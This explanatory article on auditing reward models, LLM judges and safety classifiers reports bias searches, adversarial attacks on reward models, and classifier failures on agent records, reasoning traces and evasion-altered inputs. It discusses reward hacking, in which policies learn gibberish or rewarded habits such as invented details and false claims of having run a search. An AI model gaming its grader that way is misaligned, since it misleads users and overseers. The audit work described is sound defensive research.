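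To check a new bias, the teacher adds it to the worse answers in JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. If the judge then makes more errors, the bias joins the list used to start the next round. After at most four rounds, the lists for the seven judge models ranged from 14 biases (Qwen3-8B) to 48 (Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct). The edits raised the judges' average error rate on JudgeBench by 6.9 percentage points, and by 11.1 points on mathematics.

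These counts are much less certain than the ten biases in Skywork-V2-8B, because BiasScope keeps a bias after any rise in errors. An edit with no real effect will raise the error rate about half the time. If each edit flipped 30% of a judge's verdicts at random, the change in the error rate on JudgeBench's 620 pairs would have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, and the edits that raised it would do so by just under 2 points on average. The measured rises are larger than that, so the judges do have real weaknesses, but some of the 48 entries are probably noise.

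Length is a bigger problem. On another benchmark, RewardBench, the edits raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but they also made the worse answers about a third longer. After the researchers cut the edited answers back to roughly their original length, the error rate was 27.9%. With a Mistral judge, the three figures were 34.7%, 54.7% and 36.1%. Most of the increase disappeared, but Lai, Ou and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause because some of it remained. Cutting an answer also damages it, which makes the worse answer easier to reject. Answers that the teacher had only lengthened and the researchers then cut back produced error rates of 24.6% with Llama and 29.9% with Mistral. The error rates for the biased edits, after cutting, were still 3.3 and 6.2 points higher.

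The number of biases found also depends on the teacher model used in the search. For the same Llama judge, BiasScope found 29 biases with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B. Using more answer pairs also produced more biases. A short list may therefore result from a robust judge or a weak search. Auditors should compare two judges only if the teacher and the data are the same.

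Some weaknesses carried over to larger models. The researchers used ten biases found in the smallest judge to write 6,200 new versions of JudgeBench items, kept those that Qwen3-32B got wrong with the answers in either order, and had people check the ones they kept. On the resulting 1,178 items, GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time, and the best of five models did so 20.4% of the time. These results show that searching with a small judge can find problems in larger ones. They don't measure how often the larger judges err in ordinary use, because the items were selected for having already misled one model.

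### Sparse autoencoders

Both searches rely on a language model to identify and describe a pattern. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues used on preference data, could in principle detect a pattern in the grader's internal representations that no language model would report. An auditor would run many answers through the grader, find features that correlate with higher scores, and check whether any are undesirable.

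The clearest success so far is still the one with preference data. It doesn't establish what a grader rewards, because a reward model may not have learned every preference in its data and may have acquired others elsewhere. Wang and colleagues searched a reward model directly for undesirable features that raised the score. They report that these first experiments were "not as fruitful" as their main method, but they still consider the approach viable. It would also have the sampling problem, because auditors can notice a feature only if it is active in at least some of the answers.

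### Scoring every one-word answer

An auditor who can score every possible answer doesn't need to sample. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for answers one token long in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (a token is a word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary). They had ten open reward models score every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama 3 vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens and the Gemma 2 vocabulary about 256,000.

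The models' scores differed more than one would expect from their similar benchmark results. One model put "LOVE" near the top and gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence. Another from the same developer put "freedom" near the top and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both also scored some words for minority groups extremely low. The second model ranked "homosexuals" second from last in its entire vocabulary, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear mostly in the rejected answers of safety training data, so the reward models learned to penalise the words themselves.

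Most of the models also gave higher scores to words that are common in English. After controlling for how positive or negative each word was, the researchers still found a significant effect in 5 of the 10 models for the original question, and in 8 of 10 when the question asked for the worst thing ever. Preference labels do not obviously explain this, so the researchers suspect that reward models keep some tendencies of the language models they were built from. The base model also helped explain which reward models ranked tokens similarly, beyond what their benchmark positions explained. A later study of the same ten models has a similar conclusion as its title, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026).

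This search scores every possible one-token answer, but covering two-token answers would require 16 billion scores with the Llama vocabulary. Christian and colleagues used a guided search for longer sequences and found similar biases. A low score for a single word doesn't prove that a reward model penalises a thoughtful answer containing it. When the word is a group's name, replacing only that name in real answers would test this.

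### Searching for misjudged answers

For answers of normal length, the search needs guidance, which the grader's own scores can provide. But a low score is an error only if the answer is good, and no person is available during the search to judge whether it is.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method for finding answers that a reward model scores wrongly. REFORM uses a language model trained to write the kind of answer that people prefer. During writing, it uses the reward model's scores to steer the answer towards a low score, choosing only among continuations to which the language model already assigns high probability. This should produce a good answer with a low score. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM trains a second language model on reversed preferences and steers it towards high scores. An answer counts as a failure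 if it reverses the order of a training pair, for example if the new good answer scores below the pair's original bad one.

The REFORM paper compares its method with random changes to the text and with asking a language model to vary listed attributes. All three methods found bad answers that were scored too high, but REFORM was clearly better than the other two at finding good answers that were scored too low. This is useful because auditors tend to look for bad answers that get through. Undervalued good answers are harder to notice, and a policy trained on such a grader would stop writing them.

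In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use a second reward model instead of a trusted writer. They use reinforcement learning to train a policy to write answers that the target model scores above the average for ordinary answers but the second model scores very low. They keep only the answers on which the two models disagree far more than usual, because only large disagreements turned out to be informative. In a test where a third reward model defined true quality, disagreement had almost no correlation with quality for ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation for the answers from this search (−0.70).

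The researchers attacked three leading reward models and found a different flaw in each. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of pairs in which the target preferred the search's answer and the evaluator preferred the other one.

| Target | Example of what it rewarded | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
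| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Two versions of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B passed all ten *Reward Auditor* tests on chat items, yet the search in the first row made the model fail every time, so passing a fixed list of tests doesn't rule out other failures. In the second row, people saw a failure in 83% of pairs and Llama 405B in only 24%. Part of that gap comes from a stricter rule for the LLM judges, which had to give the same verdict with the answers in both orders. But DeepSeek-R1 faced the same rule and reached 71%, so Llama 405B probably missed many real failures. The target is also a Llama model, which may explain why the two make the same mistakes. An audit that relied on Llama 405B alone would have rated this reward model as fairly robust.

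Flaws transferred poorly from one reward model to another. Answers that fooled one Nemotron model did not fool the other, although the same company built both. A developer therefore has to repeat the search for each new reward model.

### Whether the repairs hold

Both groups added the answers they found to the training data, labeled with the correct preference, and retrained the reward model from scratch. A fair test of the retrained model must use failures that were not used to retrain it.

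Pathmanathan and Huang tested whether repairing a reward model also protects it against failures that their search had not covered. They generated new answers for the 5% of training pairs that they expected to influence the model most, which added about 10% to the training data. They then edited test answers in four ways that the search had not used: adding padding, capitalising harmful words, repeating them and misspelling them. On average, these edits reduced the repaired model's accuracy less than the original's, but the repaired model did slightly worse than the original on capitalisation. On unedited pairs, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops amount to three and nine pairs and could be chance. The repair thus carried over to some unseen failures, in a reward model that was not very accurate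 to begin with. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that it would carry over to all unseen failures.

Bukharin and colleagues instead repeated the search against the repaired model, added the new failures and retrained again. After two rounds, the search found no more failures. (The section on detectors describes a related game between a Hacker and an Auditor.) They repaired only smaller reward models, with 8 billion parameters, and not the three leading ones in the table. The repaired models may also still have failures that the search cannot find. It relies on two reward models disagreeing, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it misses any bad answer that both score highly.

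Their stronger evidence comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, which does not depend on that disagreement. A policy trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with a standard reward model. In a separate experiment with a known measure of quality, the repair made the best policy only slightly better and mainly delayed the decline in quality. It would therefore add little for a developer who already stops training early, and more for one who cannot tell when to stop. The repair takes about three times as much computing as ordinary training (672 GPU hours against 224).

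Adding about 1,000 of the search's answers to the reward model's training data gave the best results, and adding more made the final policy worse. The researchers suspect that the answers were too similar, so the reward model overfit to one style of failure.

The evidence for a repair based on BiasScope is weaker. Lai, Ou and colleagues rewrote the worse answers in a preference dataset to include the biases they had found, then trained two judges on the result. Overall error rates on RewardBench fell from 14.3% to 13.3% for one judge and from 21.5% to 20.3% for the other. Training on the unedited dataset raised error rates for both judges, so the edits improved the data. But in the safety section, error rates rose from 13.6% to 20.2% for the first judge and from 13.5% to 15.4% for the second. RewardBench consists of ordinary answer pairs, so the results don't show whether the judges now resist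 biases that nobody has found yet.

Given these results, an auditor should use one kind of search to find the failures to repair in a grader and another kind to test the repaired grader. For instance, if the developers retrain the grader on answers it misjudged, searching for biases toward or against particular words is a fairer test than repeating the attack that found those answers. A short training run should follow.

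### Biases that may never arise in training

Wang and colleagues consider these biases worth knowing because it is hard to predict which ones will appear during training. A developer might still object that the finding about three spaces between words doesn't matter, since no real policy will ever write that way. The researchers concede that some of the text they tested is very far from what a language model normally writes, and that a policy may never learn to produce it.

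The formula for the optimal policy allows a rough prediction. A bonus of Δ points multiplies the odds of an attribute by e^(Δ/β), so the attribute will appear in most answers if its starting odds are higher than

e^(−Δ/β)

With β = 0.5, invented details (Δ = 2.52) have a threshold of about 0.0065, so they would take over if they already appeared in more than about 0.6% of the starting model's answers to such questions. Triple spaces (Δ = 0.41 in the table above) have a threshold of 0.44, so they would need to appear in about 31% of the starting model's answers to take over. The researchers found no triple spaces in the answers they sampled. The objection is therefore reasonable for triple spaces but wrong for invented details.

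Of the 17 candidates, nine described something that already appeared in more than 5% of the sampled answers. Claims to have run a search appeared in 15%, and praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance appeared in 33%. Training could reinforce these habits without a policy first having to discover them.

The calculation has its own weaknesses. It assumes that the bonus is the same for every answer and that the starting rate comes from the policy the developer will train, whereas the samples came from six other models. It also describes the exact optimum under a KL penalty. With a small penalty or none, training can reach a strange style in small steps, as long as each step raises the score a little. In experiments by Bukharin and colleagues, policies that began as an ordinary chat model ended up writing gibberish or leaving out punctuation, but the training deliberately aimed at such failures.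 When they instead trained an ordinary policy for too long, people found failures in only 18% to 24% of pairs, and the answers often had only minor quirks such as excessive formatting.

Developers also use graders on text that no policy in training has written. A reward model may select training examples from a web collection or rank answers from several companies' models, and badly spaced text copied from PDFs is fairly common in those sources. The auditor can therefore rank findings by how often the attribute appears in the text the grader will score, how large the bonus is, and how much harm it would do. The bonus for invented details would then need to be fixed before training starts, while the bonus for triple spaces could wait if a script counts them at every checkpoint.

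## Testing safety classifiers on unfamiliar harms, languages and formats

A reward model's scores matter only in comparison with each other, but a safety classifier must label each message or action separately as harmful or harmless. If that label depends on a score threshold, an audit result holds only for the threshold the auditor used. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier miss fewer harmful items but flag more harmless ones. What counts as harmful also depends on a written policy. A hunting forum may allow a message about rifles that a toy shop's chatbot should block, so the auditor needs to know which policy the classifier is meant to enforce before counting errors.

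### Recall, false positives and base rates

Three ratios describe a classifier's errors:

recall = harmful messages flagged / all harmful messages
false positive rate = harmless messages flagged / all harmless messages
precision = harmful messages flagged / all messages flagged

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1% are harmful, and its classifier has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 950 / 10,940, or about 9%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the same classifier would have a precision of 99%.

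Whether 9% precision is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged messages. Sending all 10,940 to a second, more careful check may be reasonable, but blocking them may not be, because 9,990 of them are harmless. To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the company would need a false positive rate of about 0.095%. By the 3/n rule, showing that the rate is that low requires testing about 3,200 harmless messages with no false alarms.

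Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, measured how the base rate (the share of harmful items) affects classifiers, using posts from the social network Bluesky. They reviewed the posts by hand under Bluesky's policy and judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts unsafe, compared with 83.7% of 1,000 posts that Bluesky's moderation service had already labelled. The precision of Meta's Llama Guard 4 (the share of flagged posts that were unsafe) was 9% on the random posts and 93% on the labelled ones. It was no better at recognising harmless posts in the labelled sample, where the published figures imply that it flagged about 20% of them, compared with about 11% in the random sample.

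The F1 score, which most of the studies below report, also depends on the base rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 100% and a precision equal to the share of harmful items. On a balanced test set its F1 is therefore 67%, which is higher than that of a classifier with a reported F1 of 60%. An auditor should ask for recall and the false positive rate, which can be used to calculate precision and F1 at any base rate.

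### How an average hides a missed category

Suppose a classifier has 95% recall on familiar harms and 20% on a new category that makes up 5% of harmful traffic. Overall recall is

0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 91%

Overall recall can hide a classifier's failure on a new category of harm. For example, a classifier might catch 95% of familiar harmful messages but only 20% of those in a new category. If the new category makes up 50 of 1,000 harmful messages, the classifier misses about 48 familiar messages and 40 new ones. Its overall recall is about 91%, only slightly below 95%, although the new category produces nearly half of all misses. If people discover that this kind of message gets through and it grows to half of harmful traffic, overall recall falls to 57.5% without any change to the classifier.

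The remedy is to report recall separately for each category, with enough examples in each. If a classifier catches 20 of 100 harmful examples in a category, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is roughly 12% to 28%, which is narrow enough to distinguish this failure from normal performance. Ten examples would be too few to show how bad the failure is.

### Building the test

The auditor can imitate an unfamiliar harm by hiding a familiar one from the classifier during training:

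1. Remove a whole category from the training data, including examples of it filed under other categories. Retrain the classifier, test it on the missing category, and compare it with the version trained on everything. Repeat for other categories.
2. Write test cases from the policies of other domains, such as banking rules for a classifier trained on social media.
3. Take the same cases and change the language, the length, the conversation structure, and whether the harm is in words or in an agent's actions.
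4. Add harmless messages that share the vocabulary of harmful ones, and report their false positive rate separately from that of ordinary traffic.

An outside auditor who cannot retrain the classifier can test it on harm categories missing from its published policy, though its training data may have included some examples of them.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) reports an experiment in which the researchers removed four randomly chosen topics from WildGuardMix, a public training set, and retrained their classifier. On three of the topics it did about as well as the version trained on everything, but its accuracy on copyright violations fell to 62.2%. The researchers call this still reasonable for an unseen topic, though the classifier was wrong nearly four times in ten. A plausible explanation is that the other three topics resembled harms that remained in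 the training data, whereas a request to reproduce a novel contains nothing that sounds dangerous. Success on one held-out topic is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will succeed on another.

Harmless look-alikes are most informative when the auditor also tests harmful messages without the usual vocabulary. Suppose the appliance company adds a classifier that sends reports of danger to a person. The auditor can write four kinds of message:

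| | Mentions smoke or fire | Mentions neither |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | "Smoke is coming out of my toaster." | "The plug gets too hot to touch." |
| No danger | "Which smoker is best for salmon?" | "Where is my refund?" |

A classifier that only looks for the words "smoke" and "fire" gets the top-left and bottom-right messages right and the other two wrong. It would get a perfect score on a test set made only of the two easy kinds.

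### Unfamiliar domains and categories

In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 classifiers on rules from more than 150 published policies in eight domains. They extracted over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories, then had language models with weak or no safety training write messages that broke each rule. For each unsafe message, they generated a harmless one on the same topic, giving more than 100,000 items in total. The table shows F1 scores for six of the classifiers.

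| Classifier | Messaging | EU AI Act | Finance | Code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 5.3 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 83.5 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 56.6 | 86.5 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 71.1 | 67.9 | 90.4 | 63.8 | 85.0 |
| MDJudge 2 | 73.7 | 64.0 | 76.9 | 56.5 | 89.1 |
| LLM Guard with GPT-4o | 76.8 | 50.8 | 85.9 | 49.0 | 83.9 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

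A company that tested WildGuard only on finance would greatly overestimate how well it works on code. Flagging everything would score 67%, but none of the 19 classifiers reached that score on code, and only Granite Guardian (3B) reached it on the EU AI Act.

A very low score may mean that the classifier's policy doesn't cover the rule being tested. Llama Guard 4 caught 75.9% of the unsafe cybersecurity items but only 3.8% of the AI Act violations. Training it on more examples of the harms Meta already lists would probably not help it catch many more AI Act violations.

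Results also varied within a domain. On rules taken from Instagram, the average F1 across all the classifiers was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. Llama Guard's average on the Instagram rules rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, though its hate speech score fell slightly between the third and fourth. Kang and colleagues conclude that newer versions cover more risks, but in their tests on European data protection law, recall fell from 60.2% with Llama Guard 2 to 24.5% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 and 3.4% with Llama Guard 4. An audit of one version therefore does not reliably predict how the next will perform.

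Two other results show why recall or F1 alone can mislead. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the unsafe legal items, among the best results in that domain, but its F1 of 62.2 implies that it also flagged about nine in ten of the harmless ones. The 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.485 against 0.423), which Kang and colleagues take as evidence that larger classifiers are not always better. But the smaller model's recall and precision were both close to 50% in every domain, as coin flips would be on balanced data.

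In the social media results, the classifiers averaged 70.1% precision and 47.9% recall, so Kang and colleagues describe them as biased towards missing harm. The same averages imply that the classifiers also over-blocked, flagging roughly one in five harmless look-alikes. The rate should be lower on ordinary messages, which are easier to recognise as harmless, but the rate on look-alikes matters a great deal to people who discuss sensitive subjects for good reasons, such as nurses or journalists.

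Kang and colleagues also tested the five strongest classifiers on unsafe items that all five had caught, altered to evade them. On average, the altered items evaded WildGuard 20% of the time and Granite Guardian (5B) 93% of the time. Evasion succeeded less often for practices that the AI Act bans than for less strictly regulated ones.

The domains are broad, but most of the policies came from Western institutions and global platforms. Language models wrote the items, so the phrasing may differ from that of people who want to break these rules.

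### From chat to agent records

An AI agent can cause harm without writing anything offensive, for example by sending a customer file to the wrong address. To detect this, a classifier has to read a record of requests, tool calls and results, but many developers have trained their classifiers only on chat.

*UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers by F1 score on three benchmarks. ATBench contains long records of agents using tools, PolicyGuardBench pairs agent records with a written policy, and DynaBench pairs conversations with user-defined rules.

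| Classifier | Main training material | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Chat | 7.3 | 59.5 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (0.6B) | Chat | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (4B) | Chat | 8.3 | 8.0 | 70.4 |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard (4B) | Agent records with policies | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard (4B) | Conversations with rules | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
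| UniGuard (0.6B) | Five formats | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |

The smallest Qwen3Guard scored between 66 and 86 on eight ordinary tests of prompts and answers, but 9.8 on agent records. A developer who relied on the ordinary tests would have had no warning of this failure. Specialised training did not reliably solve the problem. PolicyGuard scored highest on agent records with a policy attached, but lowest of the classifiers in the table on agent records without one.

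The researchers tried to fix the problem with UniGuard. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, a record of a single agent and a record of several agents working together. They then fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3Guard on about 8,500 examples, with an added objective that pulls the model's internal representations of the three versions of each case closer together. F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4, compared with 42.6 without the added objective. The average on the ordinary tests fell by only 0.35 points with the full method.

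Leaving a format out of training is also a useful test. When Pham and colleagues removed the single-agent records, UniGuard still scored 62.4 on ATBench, and it scored 63.1 when they removed only the multi-agent records instead. Each run kept the other kind of agent record, so the results show that one kind can largely substitute for the other, but not that chat examples alone would have been enough.

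The evidence on multi-agent records is less direct, because none of the three benchmarks scores them separately. Pham and colleagues instead found the nearest neighbour in another format for each example in their development set. The neighbour was the same underlying case 2.7% of the time for the original Qwen3Guard and 39.5% of the time for UniGuard. UniGuard thus captures much more of what the formats have in common, but this does not measure how many harmful multi-agent records it would catch.

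A confidence threshold chosen on one dataset may also fail on another. Pham and colleagues set a threshold on their development set so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of cases and pass the rest to a reviewer. On ATBench, a version trained without their correction for overconfidence decided only 34% of cases, while UniGuard, which includes the correction, decided 73%. UniGuard's F1 on the cases it decided was lower (75.0 against 87.5) because the uncorrected version decided only the easiest ones. With the uncorrected version, a company that sized its review team using the development set would have had far too few reviewers.

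The harmful part of a long record may never reach the classifier. *RePolicy* (2026) reports that its tests used a context of 8,192 tokens for Llama Guard 4 and capped user content at 2,048 tokens for WildGuard. To check for this problem, the auditor can put the same harmful action near the start of one long record and near the end of another. If the classifier catches only the first, the record is probably being cut off or the classifier is failing to use the later text, and more training examples of the harm would not fix either problem.

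### Reasoning traces and languages

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering, and these can contain harmful instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 classifiers on both the reasoning and the final answers. The team collected 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese and had four models respond: Qwen3-8B, Gemma-4-E4B, and a version of each with its refusals suppressed. This gave 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning trace and final answer. Three language models labelled each part by majority vote, and people reviewed items where the models could not quote valid evidence.

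The average F1 was 75.8% on prompts, 66.3% on reasoning traces and 70.5% on final answers. WildGuard's score dropped the most among the stronger classifiers, from 86.4% on prompts to 59.6% on traces. YuFeng-XGuard-8B scored highest on traces at 84.3%, down from 88.3% on prompts. PolyGuard-8B, which is unrelated to the similarly named benchmark, scored highest on prompts at 91.2% and got 82.6% on traces.

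Some of the drop comes from the base rate, since 57% of the prompts were unsafe but only 46% of the traces. That difference alone would lower F1 by about 2 points for a classifier with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate. WildGuard lost 27 points, far more than the base rate can explain. The base rate barely affects the comparison between traces and final answers, because 46% of the traces and 45% of the final answers were unsafe.

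YuFeng-XGuard-8B had the best result on traces, but it would still produce many false alarms in use. It missed 13.7% of the unsafe traces and flagged 15.8% of the safe ones. If one trace in 100 were unsafe, only about 5% of the traces it flagged would be unsafe.

Wu and colleagues also found that all 18 classifiers scored higher on Chinese reasoning traces than on English ones, and that 17 did so on prompts and on final answers. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 69.1% on English prompts and 57.4% on Chinese ones. They conclude that classifiers generally judge Chinese content better. However, they sampled the prompts for each language separately, so the Chinese items may have been easier or more often unsafe. To isolate the effect of language, an auditor should translate items from each language into the other, have a fluent speaker check that the meaning and degree of harm are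 unchanged, and compare recall and false positive rates on the matched pairs. Results from Chinese and English are also weak evidence of how classifiers perform in other languages.

Results for Google's ShieldGemma models show how much the test set-up can matter. Wu and colleagues found that the models flagged far too much safe content, while Kang and colleagues found that the 2-billion-parameter version caught only 2.6% of unsafe messages in the messaging domain and none in finance. The two groups tested different material, which may explain part of the contrast. The threshold or the wording of the policy may also explain some of it, since ShieldGemma produces a probability that the tester has to turn into a verdict. An audit report should therefore state both the threshold and the policy wording.

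### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some newer classifiers take the policy as part of their input. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, trained models to judge conversations against rules that the user supplies, and built DynaBench to test them. *SingGuard* (2026) extends the idea to images and requires the model to base each decision on the policy supplied with the request. Such a classifier could cover a new harm as soon as someone describes it, because it has learned to compare content with a rule rather than a fixed list of harms. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) offers more limited control. Users choose the active categories and the threshold for each request, but this does not by itself enable the classifier to detect a new category.

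The classifier may still ignore the policy and flag whatever it learned to flag in training. To detect this, the auditor can keep the content fixed and change the policy. Suppose an agent refunds a customer $80. This complies with a policy that allows refunds up to $100 but violates one that allows them only up to $50. A classifier that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets exactly half the items right but never both items in a pair. The auditor should therefore count a pair as correct only when both verdicts are right. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses the same design for images and includes policy definitions that were absent from training.

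In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) built such changes into a training set. Some examples change the policy but keep the agent's record, and others do the reverse. They trained three classifiers on 10,939 examples, starting from Qwen3Guard models, and tested them on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, a set of 1,000 further examples. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

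| Classifier | AdaptiveSafety: recall | False positives | DynaBench: recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (8B) | 26% | 8% | 2% | 0% |
| DynaGuard (8B) | 73% | 45% | 69% | 9% |
| AdaGuard (8B) | 82% | 3% | 75% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94% | 42% | 75% | 9% |

Qwen3Guard received the policy as context but kept to its fixed list of harms, and it missed nearly every violation in DynaBench. Training the same model to read policies improved its results greatly, so this ability can be learned. But AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did best on the benchmark that came with their own training data. Outside that benchmark, AdaGuard's false positive rate rose from 3% to 21%, and DynaGuard's from 9% to 45%. Part of DynaGuard's increase may come from the AdaptiveSafety benchmark, since GPT-5.2 also flagged 42% of the compliant examples there. Even so, an auditor should not assume that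 a classifier trained on many policies will follow a new one equally well.

The size of these differences depends on how the tester presents the policy. Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 3.7 for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard on DynaBench, while Pham and colleagues reported 70.4 for the same model on the same benchmark. The most likely reason is that the teams used different prompts or converted the model's answers into verdicts differently. Even the higher score is only slightly above the score of about 66 that a classifier would get by flagging every DynaBench item. An auditor should test the classifier with the exact prompt and settings that the company will use.

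In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues had classifiers and general models apply Bluesky's written policy to real posts. They supplemented the policy with detailed rules from the company whose software applies some of Bluesky's labels. They also collected 1,000 posts from verified organisations, such as news outlets and government bodies, and judged them all safe. The last column gives the share of those posts that each model flagged.

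| Model and policy | Precision, random posts | Recall, random posts | Safe posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 9% | 42% | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 16% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, Bluesky's policy | 30% | 83% | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 7% | 96% | 7.3% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 22% | 88% | 1.6% |

Supplying the policy helped Llama Guard 4, especially by reducing over-blocking. But Llama 4 Scout, the general model Majumdar and colleagues used as its baseline, did better on every measure. Shieldstral, which was trained to accept different policies, caught almost everything harmful but flagged 34% of all the random posts. Its general counterpart from Mistral had slightly lower recall and three times the precision. *SafeVision* (2025) found a similar pattern with images. On eight new categories, including gambling and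 cults, two specialised classifiers followed the supplied policies poorly and did much worse than general models.

These comparisons are not entirely fair to the specialised classifiers, which their developers built mainly for conversations with chatbots. The random sample also contained fewer than 30 unsafe posts, so the recall figures could be off by up to about 20 percentage points. The false positive figures are more reliable because they come from many more posts. Before paying for a specialised classifier, a company should at least compare it with a general model given the same written policy, though the general model may cost more to run.

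The wording of the policy also affects over-blocking. When Majumdar and colleagues gave general models only the names and short descriptions of the harms, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The auditor should therefore treat the policy text as part of the classifier and repeat the tests whenever someone edits it. A good score on one set of rules doesn't measure how the classifier handles harms that no rule covers. This limit matters even more if the developers plan to use the classifier's outputs as a penalty in training.

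## Tracing a model's odd behaviour back to its grader

The tests described so far start from a grader and look for its errors. Many investigations run the other way. Users or staff notice that a trained model has picked up a strange habit, and the auditor has to work out where it came from. A faulty grader is one possible source, but so are the system prompt, the fine-tuning examples and the habits of the base model. Five steps help to tell them apart:

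1. Count the behaviour in successive versions of the model, to find out when it began to rise.
2. Split the count by topic, language, product and system prompt, to find where the behaviour is most common.
3. For each reward signal used in training, compare the scores of outputs that show the behaviour with the scores of outputs for the same task that don't.
4. Check whether the behaviour also rose where the suspected signal did not apply.
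5. Remove the suspected cause, train again and repeat the count.

The first four steps narrow down the possible causes, but only retraining tests whether one of them produced the behaviour. Retraining also takes the most resources, so it is easy to leave unfinished.

### The goblin investigation

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' increasing use of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

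OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. A percentage rise doesn't show how common a habit is, since a 175% rise could mean going from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, or from 4 in 100 to 11. A count also covers only the words that someone thought to include. OpenAI later found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

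Mentions of the creatures became even more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI broke them down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses. OpenAI reasoned that a habit picked up from a general internet trend would have been spread more evenly.

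This did not yet show that a reward was the cause, because the personality's system prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language", which could explain some mentions of goblins without any special training. OpenAI suspected the model's training because the mentions had increased from one release to the next.

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to score the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, a figure some retellings misreport as a share of output pairs. A dataset where these outputs scored slightly higher counts as much as one where they scored much higher, so the figure doesn't measure the size of the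 bonus.

OpenAI does not give the number of datasets either. The smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If the datasets were independent and the reward was equally likely to favour the creatures or not in each one, 16 or more out of 21 would favour them by chance about 1.3% of the time. The same percentage across more datasets would be less likely to occur by chance. But OpenAI picked this signal out from several, so a chance result is more likely than calculated.

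A more serious difficulty is that outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Comparing edited pairs, in which only the creature changes, would be a stronger test than comparing natural outputs. If the reward favours the word itself, the developers need to correct how it scores the word. If it favours playfulness and the policy tends to be playful by mentioning goblins, the habit could return under any reward for playfulness.

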